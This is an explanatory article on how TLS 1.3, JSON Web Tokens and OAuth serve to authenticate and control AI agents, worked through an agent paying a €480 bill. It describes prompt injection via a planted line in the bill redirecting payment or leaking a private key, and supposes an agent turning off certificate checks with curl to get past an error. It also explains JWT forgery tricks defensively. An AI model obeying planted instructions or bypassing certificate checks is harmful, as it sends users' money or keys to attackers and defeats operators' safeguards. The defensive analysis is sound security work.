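# Internet security standards for controlling AI agents: TLS 1.3, JSON Web Tokens, OAuth 2.0 and time-stamping

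## AI agents, credentials and the standards they rely on

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools or services until it finishes a task. Agents can book travel, edit code or pay bills over the Internet, and the services they use need a way to check whose agent is calling, what it may do and, later, what it did. These services mostly rely on standards written for web browsers, phone apps and company servers. Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects the connection, JSON Web Tokens and OAuth 2.0 carry identities and permissions, and the Time-Stamp Protocol helps to date records. These standards largely depend on credentials, which are data that let a party prove who it is or what it may do.

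These standards are attractive for controlling AI agents because they work outside the model. If a payments service rejects a request because the agent lacks permission, the request fails regardless of how the model arrived at it. But what each standard guarantees is fairly narrow and easy to overestimate.

### The agent loop

Suppose Alice, who runs a small firm, asks a program called invoice-agent to pay a supplier's bill of €480. The bill is in her e-mail. The program calls a second agent, supplier-check, to verify the supplier, and then calls a payments service.

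Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a proposal by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and other companies, treat an agent like invoice-agent as a workload: a running piece of software that has its own identity on a network. They describe its operation in six steps, which in Alice's case go like this:

1. Alice sends her request to invoice-agent.
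2. The program sends the model a body of text, the context. It contains Alice's request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and, on later rounds, the results of earlier calls.
3. The model returns output that picks out a tool and its inputs, for example a search of Alice's mailbox for the supplier's latest message.
4. The program makes that call.
5. The e-mail service returns the bill. The program adds it to the context and goes back to step 2. On the following rounds the model's output picks out supplier-check, and then the payments service.
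6. Once the model's output or the program's own logic ends the loop, invoice-agent reports back to Alice.

The model's output determines which call comes next, but the surrounding program holds the keys, opens the connections and sends the messages. The payments service communicates only with that program and has no direct access to the model or the text that led to the request.

Kasselman and colleagues make this division a firm rule and say the model must not have access to the agent's credentials. If a password or key never enters the context, no one can trick the model into repeating it. The rule is easy to break by accident, because a key in a text file enters the context as soon as the agent reads the file.

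In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. It works because Alice's request and the supplier's e-mail reach the model as parts of the same context, and the model cannot reliably treat the request as an order and the e-mail as information. A fraudster might add a line to the bill saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay a new account without further checks. Keeping the key away from the model does not help much, because the fraudster does not need to see the key if the program will use it for him.

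Supplier-check adds another way into invoice-agent's context, because whatever it returns goes there. Invoice-agent treats it as one more service that returns an answer, but supplier-check has its own model and context.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The standards share a few cryptographic components. The simplest is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same input always gives the same hash. Changing €480 to €4,800 in a bill produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has kept only the hash of a bill can therefore check later whether a copy matches the original.

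Digital signatures need a pair of keys. A program generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone; computing the private key from the public one would take impossibly long on present computers. To sign a message m, the program typically takes the hash H(m) and combines it with its private key sk:

s = Sign(sk, H(m))

Anyone with the public key pk can then run Verify(pk, H(m), s). In practice, the check succeeds only if someone who had sk signed exactly that message, so changing one character makes it fail.

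A valid signature is evidence that a message was signed with a particular key. It is not evidence that the message is true, since a fraudster can sign a false bill with his own key. It also doesn't rule out theft, because a thief with a copy of the private key sk can produce signatures that nobody can distinguish from the owner's.

Verification also does not establish whose key pk is. A certificate addresses this with a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, such as the Internet address of the payments service. A certificate authority is the organisation that checks the name and signs the statement. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. To recognise a service it has never dealt with, invoice-agent checks the authority's signature on the certificate, and the server then proves that it holds the matching private key. A company can also run its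 own authority and issue certificates to its workloads, including agents.

Many common credentials do not use a private key. An API key is a secret string that a program sends when it calls a service, and a bearer token works for whoever holds it. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that these credentials do not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains one can use it. They add that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

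### Authentication, authorization and accountability

Authentication means establishing who is at the other end of a connection or behind a message. Authorization means deciding whether that party may do what it asks to do. Accountability means being able to work out afterwards who did what, and on whose authority.

People often confuse an agent's identity with its authority. A payments service may be certain that it is talking to invoice-agent and still have no reason to let it pay anybody. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which developed all four standards, Flanagan (2026) says that knowing which software sent a request tells her "remarkably little" about whether a service should allow it. She also points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without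 learning which person gave it. This matters for privacy because a record of an agent's requests may reveal what its user was trying to achieve as well as what the user did.

Accountability can fail even when authentication and authorisation appear to work. Suppose Alice gives invoice-agent her own password. The payments service accepts the password, confirms that Alice may make payments, and records that Alice paid €480. If the amount is wrong, the record doesn't show whether Alice or the agent made the payment. NIST describes sharing personal and company credentials with agents as common, and considers it a particular problem in finance and health, where parties should not be able to deny their transactions later. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

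Practice seems to lag well behind the standards. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, 45.6% have them use shared API keys, and the rest let them inherit people's credentials.

Even when an agent has its own credentials, "the agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (its instructions and tools), the workload running on a particular machine, and the authority a person has delegated to it. The same configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A certificate for one workload shows that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection, but does not guarantee what that process will do next. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and workload identity groups discussed a similar confusion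 at the IETF meeting, because OAuth client identifiers have never precisely distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

### The four standards and their standing

TLS prevents outsiders from reading, altering or forging messages between a client and a server. The IETF published the first version in January 1999. Version 1.3 followed in August 2018 with Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*. In July 2026, Rescorla (2026) replaced that document with a revision of the same title.

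JSON Web Token, standardised in May 2015, is a compact format for passing claims from one party to another, usually with a signature. A claim is a named statement inside the token, such as its issuer or expiry time.

OAuth 2.0, published in October 2012, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. It is incompatible with OAuth 1.0, which the IETF documented in 2010. An authorization server decides what access to grant and issues an access token. The program shows that token to the resource server, the service that holds the data or performs the action. In the example, the payments service is the resource server.

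*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies how a program sends the hash of a document to an outside authority and receives a signed statement that the hash existed by a given time.

All four are RFCs, documents in a numbered series that began in 1969 and now has more than 9,000 entries. The IETF's *About RFCs* explains that some RFCs are informational or experimental rather than standards, and that a standard starts as a Proposed Standard, a level that many never leave. TLS 1.3 and the Time-Stamp Protocol are still Proposed Standards, so the label is a poor guide to how widely people use a standard. An RFC never changes after publication, except to fix faulty formatting. Revisions get a new number, so a developer can rely on the old text staying the same.

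Much of the work specific to agents is still at the Internet-Draft stage. Anyone may write an Internet-Draft, and according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*, these documents have no formal status and may change or disappear at any time. A draft expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. An individual draft belongs to its authors, while a working-group draft, whose file name normally begins with "draft-ietf", belongs to an IETF group that can rewrite it as it likes. Farrel and Crocker (2014), in *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups*, stress that adopting a draft means agreeing to work on it, not approving everything in it, and that the group may never publish it.

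This standing can change quickly, as it did for the proposal with the six-step loop. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues still listed that proposal, by Kasselman and colleagues, as an individual submission. By September the working group on workload identity, WIMSE, had adopted it and replaced it with a group draft named after the model at its centre, the Agent Identity Management System. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from an engineer at Anthropic, adapts that model to platforms that host many agents for each customer. A company that implements Carleton's draft today therefore relies on two unfinished documents.

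Government guidance is at a similarly early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments.

### What could go wrong with a payment of €480

Alice's payment can fail in at least five ways, and they call for different defences.

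- A false server. An attacker diverts the connection, and invoice-agent sends its payment order and its access token to a machine posing as the payments service.
- A stolen token. Someone finds the access token in a log file and uses it to make payments of his own.
- An excessive permission. Alice meant to allow one payment of €480, but the token allows any payment to anyone.
- An altered bill. A fraudster changes the account number in the e-mail, or plants an instruction there. Every connection and credential is in order, and the money goes to the fraudster.
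- A disputed log. Months later Alice denies having asked for the payment, and the only evidence against her is a log that the operator of invoice-agent could have edited.

The altered bill is a difficult case because identity standards can show that an authorised agent sent the order, but the agent can act within its permission and still go against what Alice wanted.

### What agents change

None of these failures is unique to AI. Fisher and Galluzzo make the same point about the identity problems they describe, which they say have troubled the field for decades. However, agents weaken some assumptions about clients that used to be fairly safe.

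One assumption is that the client is a fixed program. A developer can read the code of an ordinary payment app and find every kind of request it will send. The code of invoice-agent may be just as fixed, but its requests depend on a model's output, and Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. NIST expects agents to try several routes to a goal, and warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a credential that someone left unprotected. A developer can still limit which tools the surrounding program will call, but within those limits, checking the software's identity no longer gives much idea of what it will do.

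The usual OAuth procedure for access on a user's behalf also assumes that the user is present to log in through a web browser and approve the request. Alice may be asleep when invoice-agent needs access to another service. The program could send a question to her phone each time, but NIST compares the likely result to an attack in which criminals flood people with login prompts until they approve one. A user who gets too many requests learns to click "allow" without reading them, and her approval is then very weak evidence of what she wanted.

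Permissions also work best when someone knows the actions in advance. Alice said "pay the bill", and somebody has to turn that into a scope, a short label for a kind of access such as "payments.create", preferably with a payee and a limit attached. Kasselman and colleagues assume this happens in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but their proposal leaves out the method, which is a major omission. If a developer sets the permission beforehand, it will probably be broad enough to cover any bill Alice might receive. If the model derives it from the context, a planted line in the supplier's e-mail can influence how much access the agent requests as well as whom it pays.

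## TLS 1.3: authenticating the two ends of a connection

Each call from invoice-agent crosses networks that neither Alice nor the payments service controls. TLS works in two stages to defend against false servers and eavesdroppers. During the handshake, the client and server agree on secret keys, and the server, sometimes along with the client, proves its identity. The record protocol then uses those keys to protect everything the two sides send.

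### The handshake

The two sides have to agree on a secret while an attacker may be listening. They usually do this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Take a public number g. The client picks a random secret a and sends g^a, and the server picks a random secret b and sends g^b. Each side then combines what it received with its own secret:

Z = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b

The arithmetic takes place in a setting, typically an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to compute a from g^a on present computers. A listener who sees both messages therefore can't work out Z. However, an attacker who can intercept messages could run one exchange with the client and another with the server. The handshake includes certificates and signatures to prevent this.

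Suppose the payments service uses mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates. The handshake that Rescorla specifies then goes as follows:

1. ClientHello. Invoice-agent's program sends 32 random bytes, the TLS versions and encryption algorithms it supports, and g^a.
2. ServerHello. The server chooses from these options and replies with its own random bytes and g^b. Both sides can now compute Z, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake with keys derived from it.
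3. EncryptedExtensions and CertificateRequest. The first message carries the remaining settings. The server sends the second only if it wants a certificate from the client.
4. The server's Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished. These contain the server's certificate, a signature made with the matching private key, and a checksum that requires the new shared keys.
5. The client's Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished. Invoice-agent's program checks the server's messages and answers with the same three of its own.
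6. Application data. The program can now send its access token and the order to pay €480.

The signature in CertificateVerify covers a hash of the whole conversation so far, called the transcript hash:

T = Hash(M1 || M2 || … || Mn)

Here M1 to Mn are the handshake messages and || means joining them end to end. The transcript includes g^a, g^b and both sets of random bytes. An attacker in the middle would create two different transcripts and would need the payments service's private key to sign the one that invoice-agent sees. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because the random bytes change with each handshake. Before signing, each side adds a fixed phrase that names its role, so nobody can pass off a client's signature as a server's.

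The Finished message is an HMAC, a hash that only someone with the right key can compute or check. It confirms that both sides have the same keys and saw the same messages. If an attacker deletes the stronger algorithms from the ClientHello to force a weaker choice, the client's and server's transcripts differ and the check fails.

Client authentication is easier to get wrong. A client without a suitable certificate sends an empty Certificate message, and the server may end the connection or continue with an anonymous client. So a payments service that requests certificates but doesn't require them will let anonymous callers through to whatever checks come next. Rescorla points out that a client can't tell from TLS alone whether the server accepted its certificate. If invoice-agent needs to know, the payments service has to tell it in an application message.

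TLS 1.3 protects the client's privacy by having the server prove its identity first. The client, invoice-agent, reveals its certificate only to a server it has already authenticated. Outsiders see neither certificate.

### Keys, records and the exporter

The two sides don't encrypt with Z directly. They feed it into a key schedule, a fixed series of steps built on a function called HKDF. One half of HKDF, Extract, mixes a new secret into the current one. The other half, Expand, turns a secret into separate keys for separate purposes. In outline, the schedule has three stages:

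Early Secret = Extract(0, PSK)

Handshake Secret = Extract(Early Secret′, Z)

Main Secret = Extract(Handshake Secret′, 0)

PSK is a pre-shared key, usually from an earlier connection between the same two parties. If there is none, a string of zeros takes its place. The prime marks a small extra derivation between stages. The client's key for application data then comes from

Derive-Secret(Main Secret, "c ap traffic", ClientHello … server Finished)

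The last input to the key derivation is the handshake transcript through the server's Finished message, so two connections with the same pre-shared key get different traffic keys. The server encrypts its data with a separate key, derived using the label "s ap traffic".

The record protocol cuts the data into records of up to 16,384 bytes and encrypts each with an algorithm that also detects changes. Besides the key, this algorithm needs a number that never repeats under the same key, called a nonce. Both sides compute it as

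nonce = IV XOR i

where IV is a secret value from the key schedule and i is the record's number, starting at zero. Nobody sends i over the network, because each side keeps its own count. Suppose an attacker removes record 5. The receiver will try to decrypt record 6 with the number 5, the check will fail, and the receiver must end the connection. The same thing happens if the attacker repeats a record or swaps two.

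If the end of a conversation is cut off, no later record arrives to expose the gap. TLS therefore marks the end with a closing message, close_notify. If the underlying connection breaks before that message arrives, the receiver can't know whether it has all the data. By checking for close_notify, an agent's program can avoid treating half a list of unpaid bills as the full list.

A key can also safely encrypt only a limited amount of data. For AES-GCM, a common encryption algorithm, Rescorla sets the limit at about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes. Before reaching it, a program must either close the connection or send a KeyUpdate message and switch to a new key derived from the old one.

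The schedule has one more output that matters for agents. The exporter lets an application derive a value unique to the current connection:

TLS-Exporter(label, context, length) = HKDF-Expand-Label(Derive-Secret(exporter secret, label, ""), "exporter", Hash(context), length)

The label identifies the value's purpose, the context can hold extra data, and HKDF-Expand-Label is Expand with a label attached. Both ends can compute the value without sending it. An attacker who runs a separate connection to each side gets two different values, so if invoice-agent signs the value, the payments service can tell that the signature belongs to this connection. *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3* (Whited, 2022) defines a standard value for this purpose, and services can use exporter values to make a stolen token useless on another connection. The exporter secret depends on the transcript only up to the server's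 Finished message, so it identifies the connection but does not cover the client's certificate.

### What changed in July 2026

RFC 9846 replaced RFC 8446 as the specification of TLS 1.3, but Rescorla calls it a minor update. The version number stays the same, and programs built to either specification can still connect to each other. Most of the changes tighten rules that good implementations already followed.

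The revision's most useful change forbids a program from using the same key share, the g^a or g^b above, in more than one connection. Reuse saves a little computation, but it lets one stolen secret expose many connections. The revision also forbids falling back to TLS 1.0 or 1.1, requires programs to change keys before the limit, which was previously only advised, and caps the number of key changes. Its description of key exchange now allows for methods other than Diffie-Hellman, which the move to post-quantum cryptography needs. It also renames the "master secret" the "main secret", though the labels inside the formulas keep the old word because changing them would break compatibility.

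In the same month, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) made the rule in its title current best practice. This rule applies to new protocols, including any for agents, but an agent that calls an older web service may still end up using TLS 1.2.

### What TLS guarantees, and against whom

Rescorla assumes an attacker who has complete control of the network and can read, delay, delete, alter and invent messages. The attacker does not control either end, doesn't have either end's keys, and can't get a trusted authority to issue a false certificate. Under those assumptions, TLS 1.3 offers the following.

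| Guarantee | What it means in Alice's case | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Server identity | The server holds the private key for the payments service's certificate | The program checks the certificate and the name in it |
| Client identity (optional) | The client holds the private key for invoice-agent's certificate | The server demands a certificate and checks it |
| Confidentiality | Outsiders can't read the token or the payment order | Both ends keep the keys secret |
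| Integrity | Outsiders can't change, insert, repeat or reorder records unnoticed | The records belong to one connection and are not early data |
| Forward secrecy | Someone who records the traffic and steals a certificate's private key next year still can't decrypt it | The handshake used fresh key shares, and both ends erased the connection's secrets |

Agents are most likely to lose the protection in the first row. TLS largely relies on the program using it to check names and certificates, and developers sometimes turn the check off to get rid of an error message. An agent that can run commands could do the same. For instance, the download tool curl has a one-letter option that accepts any certificate, and a model trying to get past a failed connection may well use it. The connection would still be encrypted, but an attacker could be at the other end. An operator can prevent this by routing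 all of the agent's connections through code that the model can't change.

The effect of a theft depends on which key is stolen. A thief with invoice-agent's private key can pose as invoice-agent, but can't pose as the payments service to it. A thief with the current traffic secret can read everything that follows on that connection, even after a KeyUpdate, because he can compute the new keys too. Only a fresh handshake shuts him out, so agents that run for days have a reason not to keep one connection open throughout.

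Encryption alone doesn't hide the length and timing of TLS records. When there are only a few possible messages, an observer may be able to guess from these which one was sent. TLS lets programs pad their records to hide the true length, but the programs must decide when to pad and by how much.

All of this assumes that nobody can break the underlying mathematics, but a large enough quantum computer could break both Diffie-Hellman and the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that TLS 1.3 programs must support. Key exchange is more urgent, because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later, whereas a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the connection. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) standardised exchanges that combine an elliptic-curve secret with one from ML-KEM, an algorithm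 designed to withstand quantum computers, but it doesn't cover signatures. An attacker has to break both parts of the exchange, and the client key share grows from 32 bytes to 1,216 in the most widely used version. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM, though the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that it does not break ML-KEM. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then confirmed that the discovery is valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work, but declined to identify the algorithms or say whether quantum computers are involved, as Martin (2026) reports in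 *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. US and British officials see no immediate widespread threat, yet the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up the transition at once. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether TLS is affected, so it is sensible to turn on the combined exchange and keep algorithms easy to replace, which the NCSC also recommends.

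### Why a payment must not travel in early data

An ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake takes one round trip before the client can send its request. A returning client can skip this wait if the server gave it a ticket for a pre-shared key during an earlier connection. The client can then send the ticket and encrypted data along with its ClientHello. This data is called early data, or 0-RTT ("zero round-trip time").

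An attacker may be able to replay this data because the client sends it before the server has contributed anything new to the keys. In a normal connection, the server's fresh random bytes go into the keys, so an old recording won't decrypt. The keys for early data depend only on the pre-shared key and the ClientHello. An attacker can copy the ClientHello and the early data, without being able to read the data, and send both to another of the payments service's machines, which may accept them. If it does, and the data contains the order to pay €480, the supplier gets paid twice. Rescorla gives transferring money as an example of this danger.

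Servers can reduce the risk by accepting each ticket only once, or by remembering recent ClientHellos and rejecting copies. Both methods need machines to share records quickly, which is hard when a service runs in many data centres. Checking that a ClientHello is recent is not enough either. Rescorla suggests a window of around ten seconds to allow for network delays, and an attacker could send a huge number of copies in that time. The client cannot know which defence a server uses.

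Replaying even a "stop" command can do harm, although stopping an agent twice in a row has the same effect as stopping it once. Suppose Alice stops invoice-agent, fixes a problem and restarts it. An attacker who replays the old "stop" can halt it again whenever he likes, and one who replays an old "resume" can restart an agent that she stopped for good reason. Early data also lacks guaranteed forward secrecy, so a later theft of the server's ticket keys may expose that data.

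Rescorla forbids applications from using early data without a profile that specifies which messages are safe, and TLS software must leave early data off unless the application requests it. An agent gains little from it anyway, because it saves one round trip, usually a fraction of a second, while a single call to the model often takes much longer.

The payments service can still receive duplicate orders when early data is turned off. If a connection breaks after the service has acted on an order but before its answer arrives, invoice-agent's program may resend the order over a new connection, and TLS will treat the second order as new. The payments service needs a unique number on each order so that it can recognise the repeat.

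### How an agent gets a certificate

Someone has to give invoice-agent a name, a private key and a certificate before it can prove its identity in mutual TLS. Putting a long-lived key in a configuration file would work, but it would create the same problem as API keys that people leave unsecured. Large computing platforms have a better method for their ordinary workloads, and it also works for agents.

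SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives each workload a name in the form of a web-style address, for example:

spiffe://alicefirm.example/agents/invoice-agent

The part after the two slashes is the trust domain, the organisation or system whose authority vouches for the name. The rest identifies the workload within it. The certificate carries this address in the field where a website's certificate has its domain name. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) group uses the same basic design, and Kasselman and colleagues base their proposal for agents on that design.

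The harder problem is deciding which program deserves the name. SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, runs a helper process on each machine and goes through roughly these steps:

1. The helper proves which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
2. Invoice-agent's program asks the helper for its identity over a channel that exists only on that machine. It doesn't need a password.
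3. The helper asks the operating system about the caller. It may learn the user account, the container the program runs in and the software image that the container came from.
4. The helper compares these facts with rules that an administrator registered earlier.
5. If they match, the helper hands over a private key and a certificate from the company's own authority.

The program therefore needs no initial secret to get its later ones. The certificate is typically valid for about an hour, so a stolen key soon stops working for new handshakes. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires.

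However, an agent can keep its access after a short-lived certificate expires, because TLS does not close the connection. A server's tickets can also last up to seven days, and a client that returns with a ticket doesn't present its certificate again. Rescorla recommends that servers take the certificate's lifetime into account when they limit such returns. A payments service that ignores this advice could go on accepting an agent for days after its one-hour certificate expires.

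The checks in steps 3 and 4 have a weakness that matters more for agents than for ordinary software. If the rules cover only the container and the user account, any program that runs there will pass. An agent with a tool for running commands can start such a program, and a planted instruction could make the agent use it to fetch the private key and print it into the model's context. The operator should run the command tool in a separate container under its own identity, or keep the key in a process that the tool can't reach.

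Even a careful check covers only what the operating system can detect. It can confirm that the expected software image is running, but the instructions the program loads from a database and the model it calls at another company may change without affecting the certificate.

### Do public authorities still issue client certificates?

In December 2026, public TLS certificates can still be used to authenticate clients as well as servers, but this is about to end. A certificate lists its permitted uses, and for years public authorities routinely included both. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will accept only server authentication in new public TLS certificates from the authorities it trusts.

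Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, has already stopped issuing them for client authentication. According to its *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025), customers who opted for extra time could get client certificates until 8 July 2026. DigiCert, a large commercial authority, dropped client authentication from its standard certificates in October 2025. According to DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*, the company still includes client authentication on request until 1 March 2027, and certificates issued before then keep working until they expire.

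This makes little difference for agents that call services inside one company, where a private authority is the better choice because the company decides who gets a certificate and which services accept it. Invoice-agent's case is harder, because the payments service belongs to somebody else and has no reason to trust an authority that Alice's firm set up. The two sides could exchange their authorities' public keys in advance, or the service could register invoice-agent's own key when Alice opens her account. DigiCert also offers a separate system of certificates for use between organisations, outside the browsers' rules. All of these have to be arranged beforehand. A browser can check the identity of a website it has never visited, but there will soon be no equally general way for a website to check an unfamiliar agent by its TLS certificate.

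### Where the connection stops helping

Even if the payments service checks invoice-agent's certificate properly, the software that handles payments may never receive it. Large services usually put a proxy in front of their applications to spread the load or filter out attacks, and the TLS connection ends there. The proxy then opens a second connection to the payments application, so the application's direct caller is the proxy. Rescorla states that the security analysis covers each connection separately.

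The proxy can pass on the agent's identity in an extra request header. This is safe only if the proxy removes any such header that a client adds, and nobody can reach the application without going through the proxy. Otherwise an attacker can claim to be "invoice-agent" by adding the header to his own request. Even when both conditions hold, the application relies on the proxy being trustworthy and correctly configured instead of on a cryptographic proof.

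Proxies also complicate authentication on the agent's side. A company that wants to monitor what its agents send can't read the encrypted traffic from outside, so it may route their calls through a proxy that decrypts and inspects them. But the proxy can't complete the handshake with the payments service as invoice-agent unless it has invoice-agent's private key. The company must either give the proxy that key, let the proxy use its own identity, or monitor the data inside the agent's program before it is encrypted. With the last option, the agent still authenticates as itself, but the monitoring works only if the agent can't bypass the program.

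A more basic limit is that TLS authenticates a key, not the model, the context or Alice's wishes behind a request. With the altered bill, TLS protects both the fraudster's planted line on its way from the genuine e-mail service and the resulting order to pay him on its way to the genuine payments service. Neither handshake has anything to detect, because no one has impersonated anybody or tampered with the traffic.

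TLS also doesn't prove to a third party what each end sent. If invoice-agent's operator saved all the encrypted records with their keys and later showed them to a court as proof that the payments service had confirmed the €480, the service could reasonably object that the operator made them up. Both ends of a TLS connection have the keys for both directions, so either can produce a valid record that the other never sent. The signatures in the handshake cover only the setup of the connection, not the data that follows. To provide evidence that a third party can check, the sender has to sign the message itself.

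## JSON Web Tokens: signed statements about an agent

A TLS connection may end at a proxy, but a JSON Web Token (JWT) travels inside the request and can reach the payments application unchanged. The application can then check the authorization server's signature itself. Invoice-agent only carries the token and can't give itself more access by editing it.

### Building a token

Suppose Alice has approved the payment and the authorization server, at login.payments.example, is about to issue an access token. It starts with a header in JSON, a common text format for data:

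```
{"alg":"ES256","typ":"at+jwt","kid":"k12"}
```

The alg field names the signature algorithm, here an elliptic-curve signature over a SHA-256 hash. The typ field marks the token as an access token, and kid identifies which of the server's keys made the signature. The server then writes the claims:

```
{"iss":"https://login.payments.example",
 "sub":"alice-7291",
 "aud":"https://api.payments.example",
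 "client_id":"invoice-agent",
 "scope":"payments.create",
 "iat":1796464800,
 "exp":1796465100,
 "jti":"p7Q2xk"}
```

It turns the two texts into a token in three steps:

1. It encodes each text in base64url, which writes every three bytes as four characters that are safe in a web address. The header becomes eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIsInR5cCI6ImF0K2p3dCIsImtpZCI6ImsxMiJ9.
2. It joins the results with a dot: m = base64url(header) || "." || base64url(claims).
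3. It signs m and adds the signature after another dot: token = m || "." || base64url(Sign(sk, H(m))).

The result is a single line of about 400 characters. The signature protects the header and the claims against changes. But anyone who obtains the token can decode it and read that alice-7291 uses invoice-agent to make payments, because base64url is not encryption.

The format also allows HS256, an HMAC computed with a secret that the issuer and the recipient share. With HS256, the payments service could make tokens as well as check them, so a token would be no better evidence in a dispute than a TLS record.

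### Who the token is about

The 2015 standard defines seven general claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Value in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | Who issued the token | The authorization server |
| sub (subject) | Whom the token is about | Alice's account |
| aud (audience) | Which service should accept it | The payments service |
| exp (expiry) | When it stops being valid | 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
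| nbf (not before) | When it starts being valid | Absent |
| iat (issued at) | When the issuer made it | 10:00 UTC on the same day |
| jti (token ID) | A unique label for this token | p7Q2xk |

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. All seven claims are optional in the general standard, so applications choose the ones they need. For access tokens, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021; RFC 9068) requires every claim in the table except nbf, and adds client_id, which identifies the program that asked for the token. It also requires a signature and recommends a public-key algorithm.

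Kasselman and colleagues use these claims for agents unchanged, with client_id naming the agent and sub naming the user. The payments service can therefore record that invoice-agent paid €480 for Alice, which it couldn't do when the agent used her password. If invoice-agent acts on its own behalf, client_id and sub normally both identify the agent. A user might pick an account name that matches a program's identifier, so the service needs to keep the two kinds of name apart.

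The client_id doesn't show which running copy of invoice-agent received the token, although the authorization server can record that with the jti. If invoice-agent hands work to supplier-check, the token also needs an act claim to show who is acting for whom.

### Checks before the payment

The payments service should make the following checks in order, and reject the token if any of them fails.

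| Step | Check | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The token has three base64url parts and no stray characters | A token in another format, which two pieces of code may read differently |
| 2 | typ is "at+jwt" | Another kind of token passed off as an access token |
| 3 | alg is on the service's own list for this issuer | A token with no signature, or with an HMAC made from a public key |
| 4 | iss is an issuer the service accepts, and the key belongs to that issuer | A token the attacker signed with his own key |
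| 5 | The signature matches | Altered claims |
| 6 | aud includes the payments service | A token meant for another service |
| 7 | exp is in the future, and any nbf is in the past | Use of an old token, or of one that isn't valid yet |
| 8 | sub and client_id are known, and the scope covers the request | A genuine token used for more than it allows |

Until step 5 is complete, an attacker may have written everything in the token. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) warns that even looking up the key can be dangerous. If a service pastes the kid value into a database query, an attacker can put his own query in that field. Another header field, jku, holds a web address for fetching keys, and an attacker can point it at a machine inside the company's network. The service is safer keeping each issuer's key address in its own configuration.

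Step 7 is inexact. Clocks differ, so services commonly accept tokens for up to a few minutes after they expire. That could nearly double the life of a five-minute token like Alice's.

### How forged tokens got through

The alg field lets issuers move to better algorithms over time. It also specifies how the token should be verified, and several well-known failures came from software that used whatever algorithm the field named.

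The simplest attack uses the value "none", which the standard allows for tokens that have some other protection. An attacker edits the claims, sets alg to "none" and deletes the signature, and a poorly written library reports the token as valid. Some developers blocked the exact word "none", but their software ignored capitalization when it later read the field, so "noNE" got past the block and was treated as "none". This is why Sheffer and colleagues want a list of permitted algorithms instead of a list of forbidden ones.

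Developers keep making the same mistake. *The Shadow of JWT-Based Authentication*, by the security company AhnLab, lists cases in Apache Pulsar and two widely used libraries, one of which fell back on "none" when the developer didn't specify an algorithm. According to *CVE-2026-28802*, an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, some versions of Authlib, a Python library for building OAuth servers, accepted "none" with an empty signature as recently as 2026.

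A cleverer attack confuses public-key signatures with shared secrets. Suppose the payments service calls verify(token, pk), where pk is the issuer's RSA public key. The library expects the header to contain RS256, an RSA signature. The attacker writes HS256 instead and computes

s = HMAC(pk, m)

The library reads HS256, uses pk as the HMAC secret, gets the same value and accepts the token. The attacker needs no secret, since the issuer publishes pk. The defence is to tie each key to exactly one algorithm and check this at every use.

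An attacker can also sign a token with his own key and put the matching public key in the header. A library that checks the signature against that key will accept the token. OSV's *CVE-2026-27962* (2026) describes this flaw in Authlib versions before 1.6.9 and rates its severity 9.1 out of 10. A third flaw followed in September. Intruder's *CVE-2026-96760* (2026) describes an Authlib function that returned the contents of a token in a different JSON format as verified without checking for a signature. Authlib failed at the same basic check three times in one year, which suggests that published advice alone doesn't prevent such failures.

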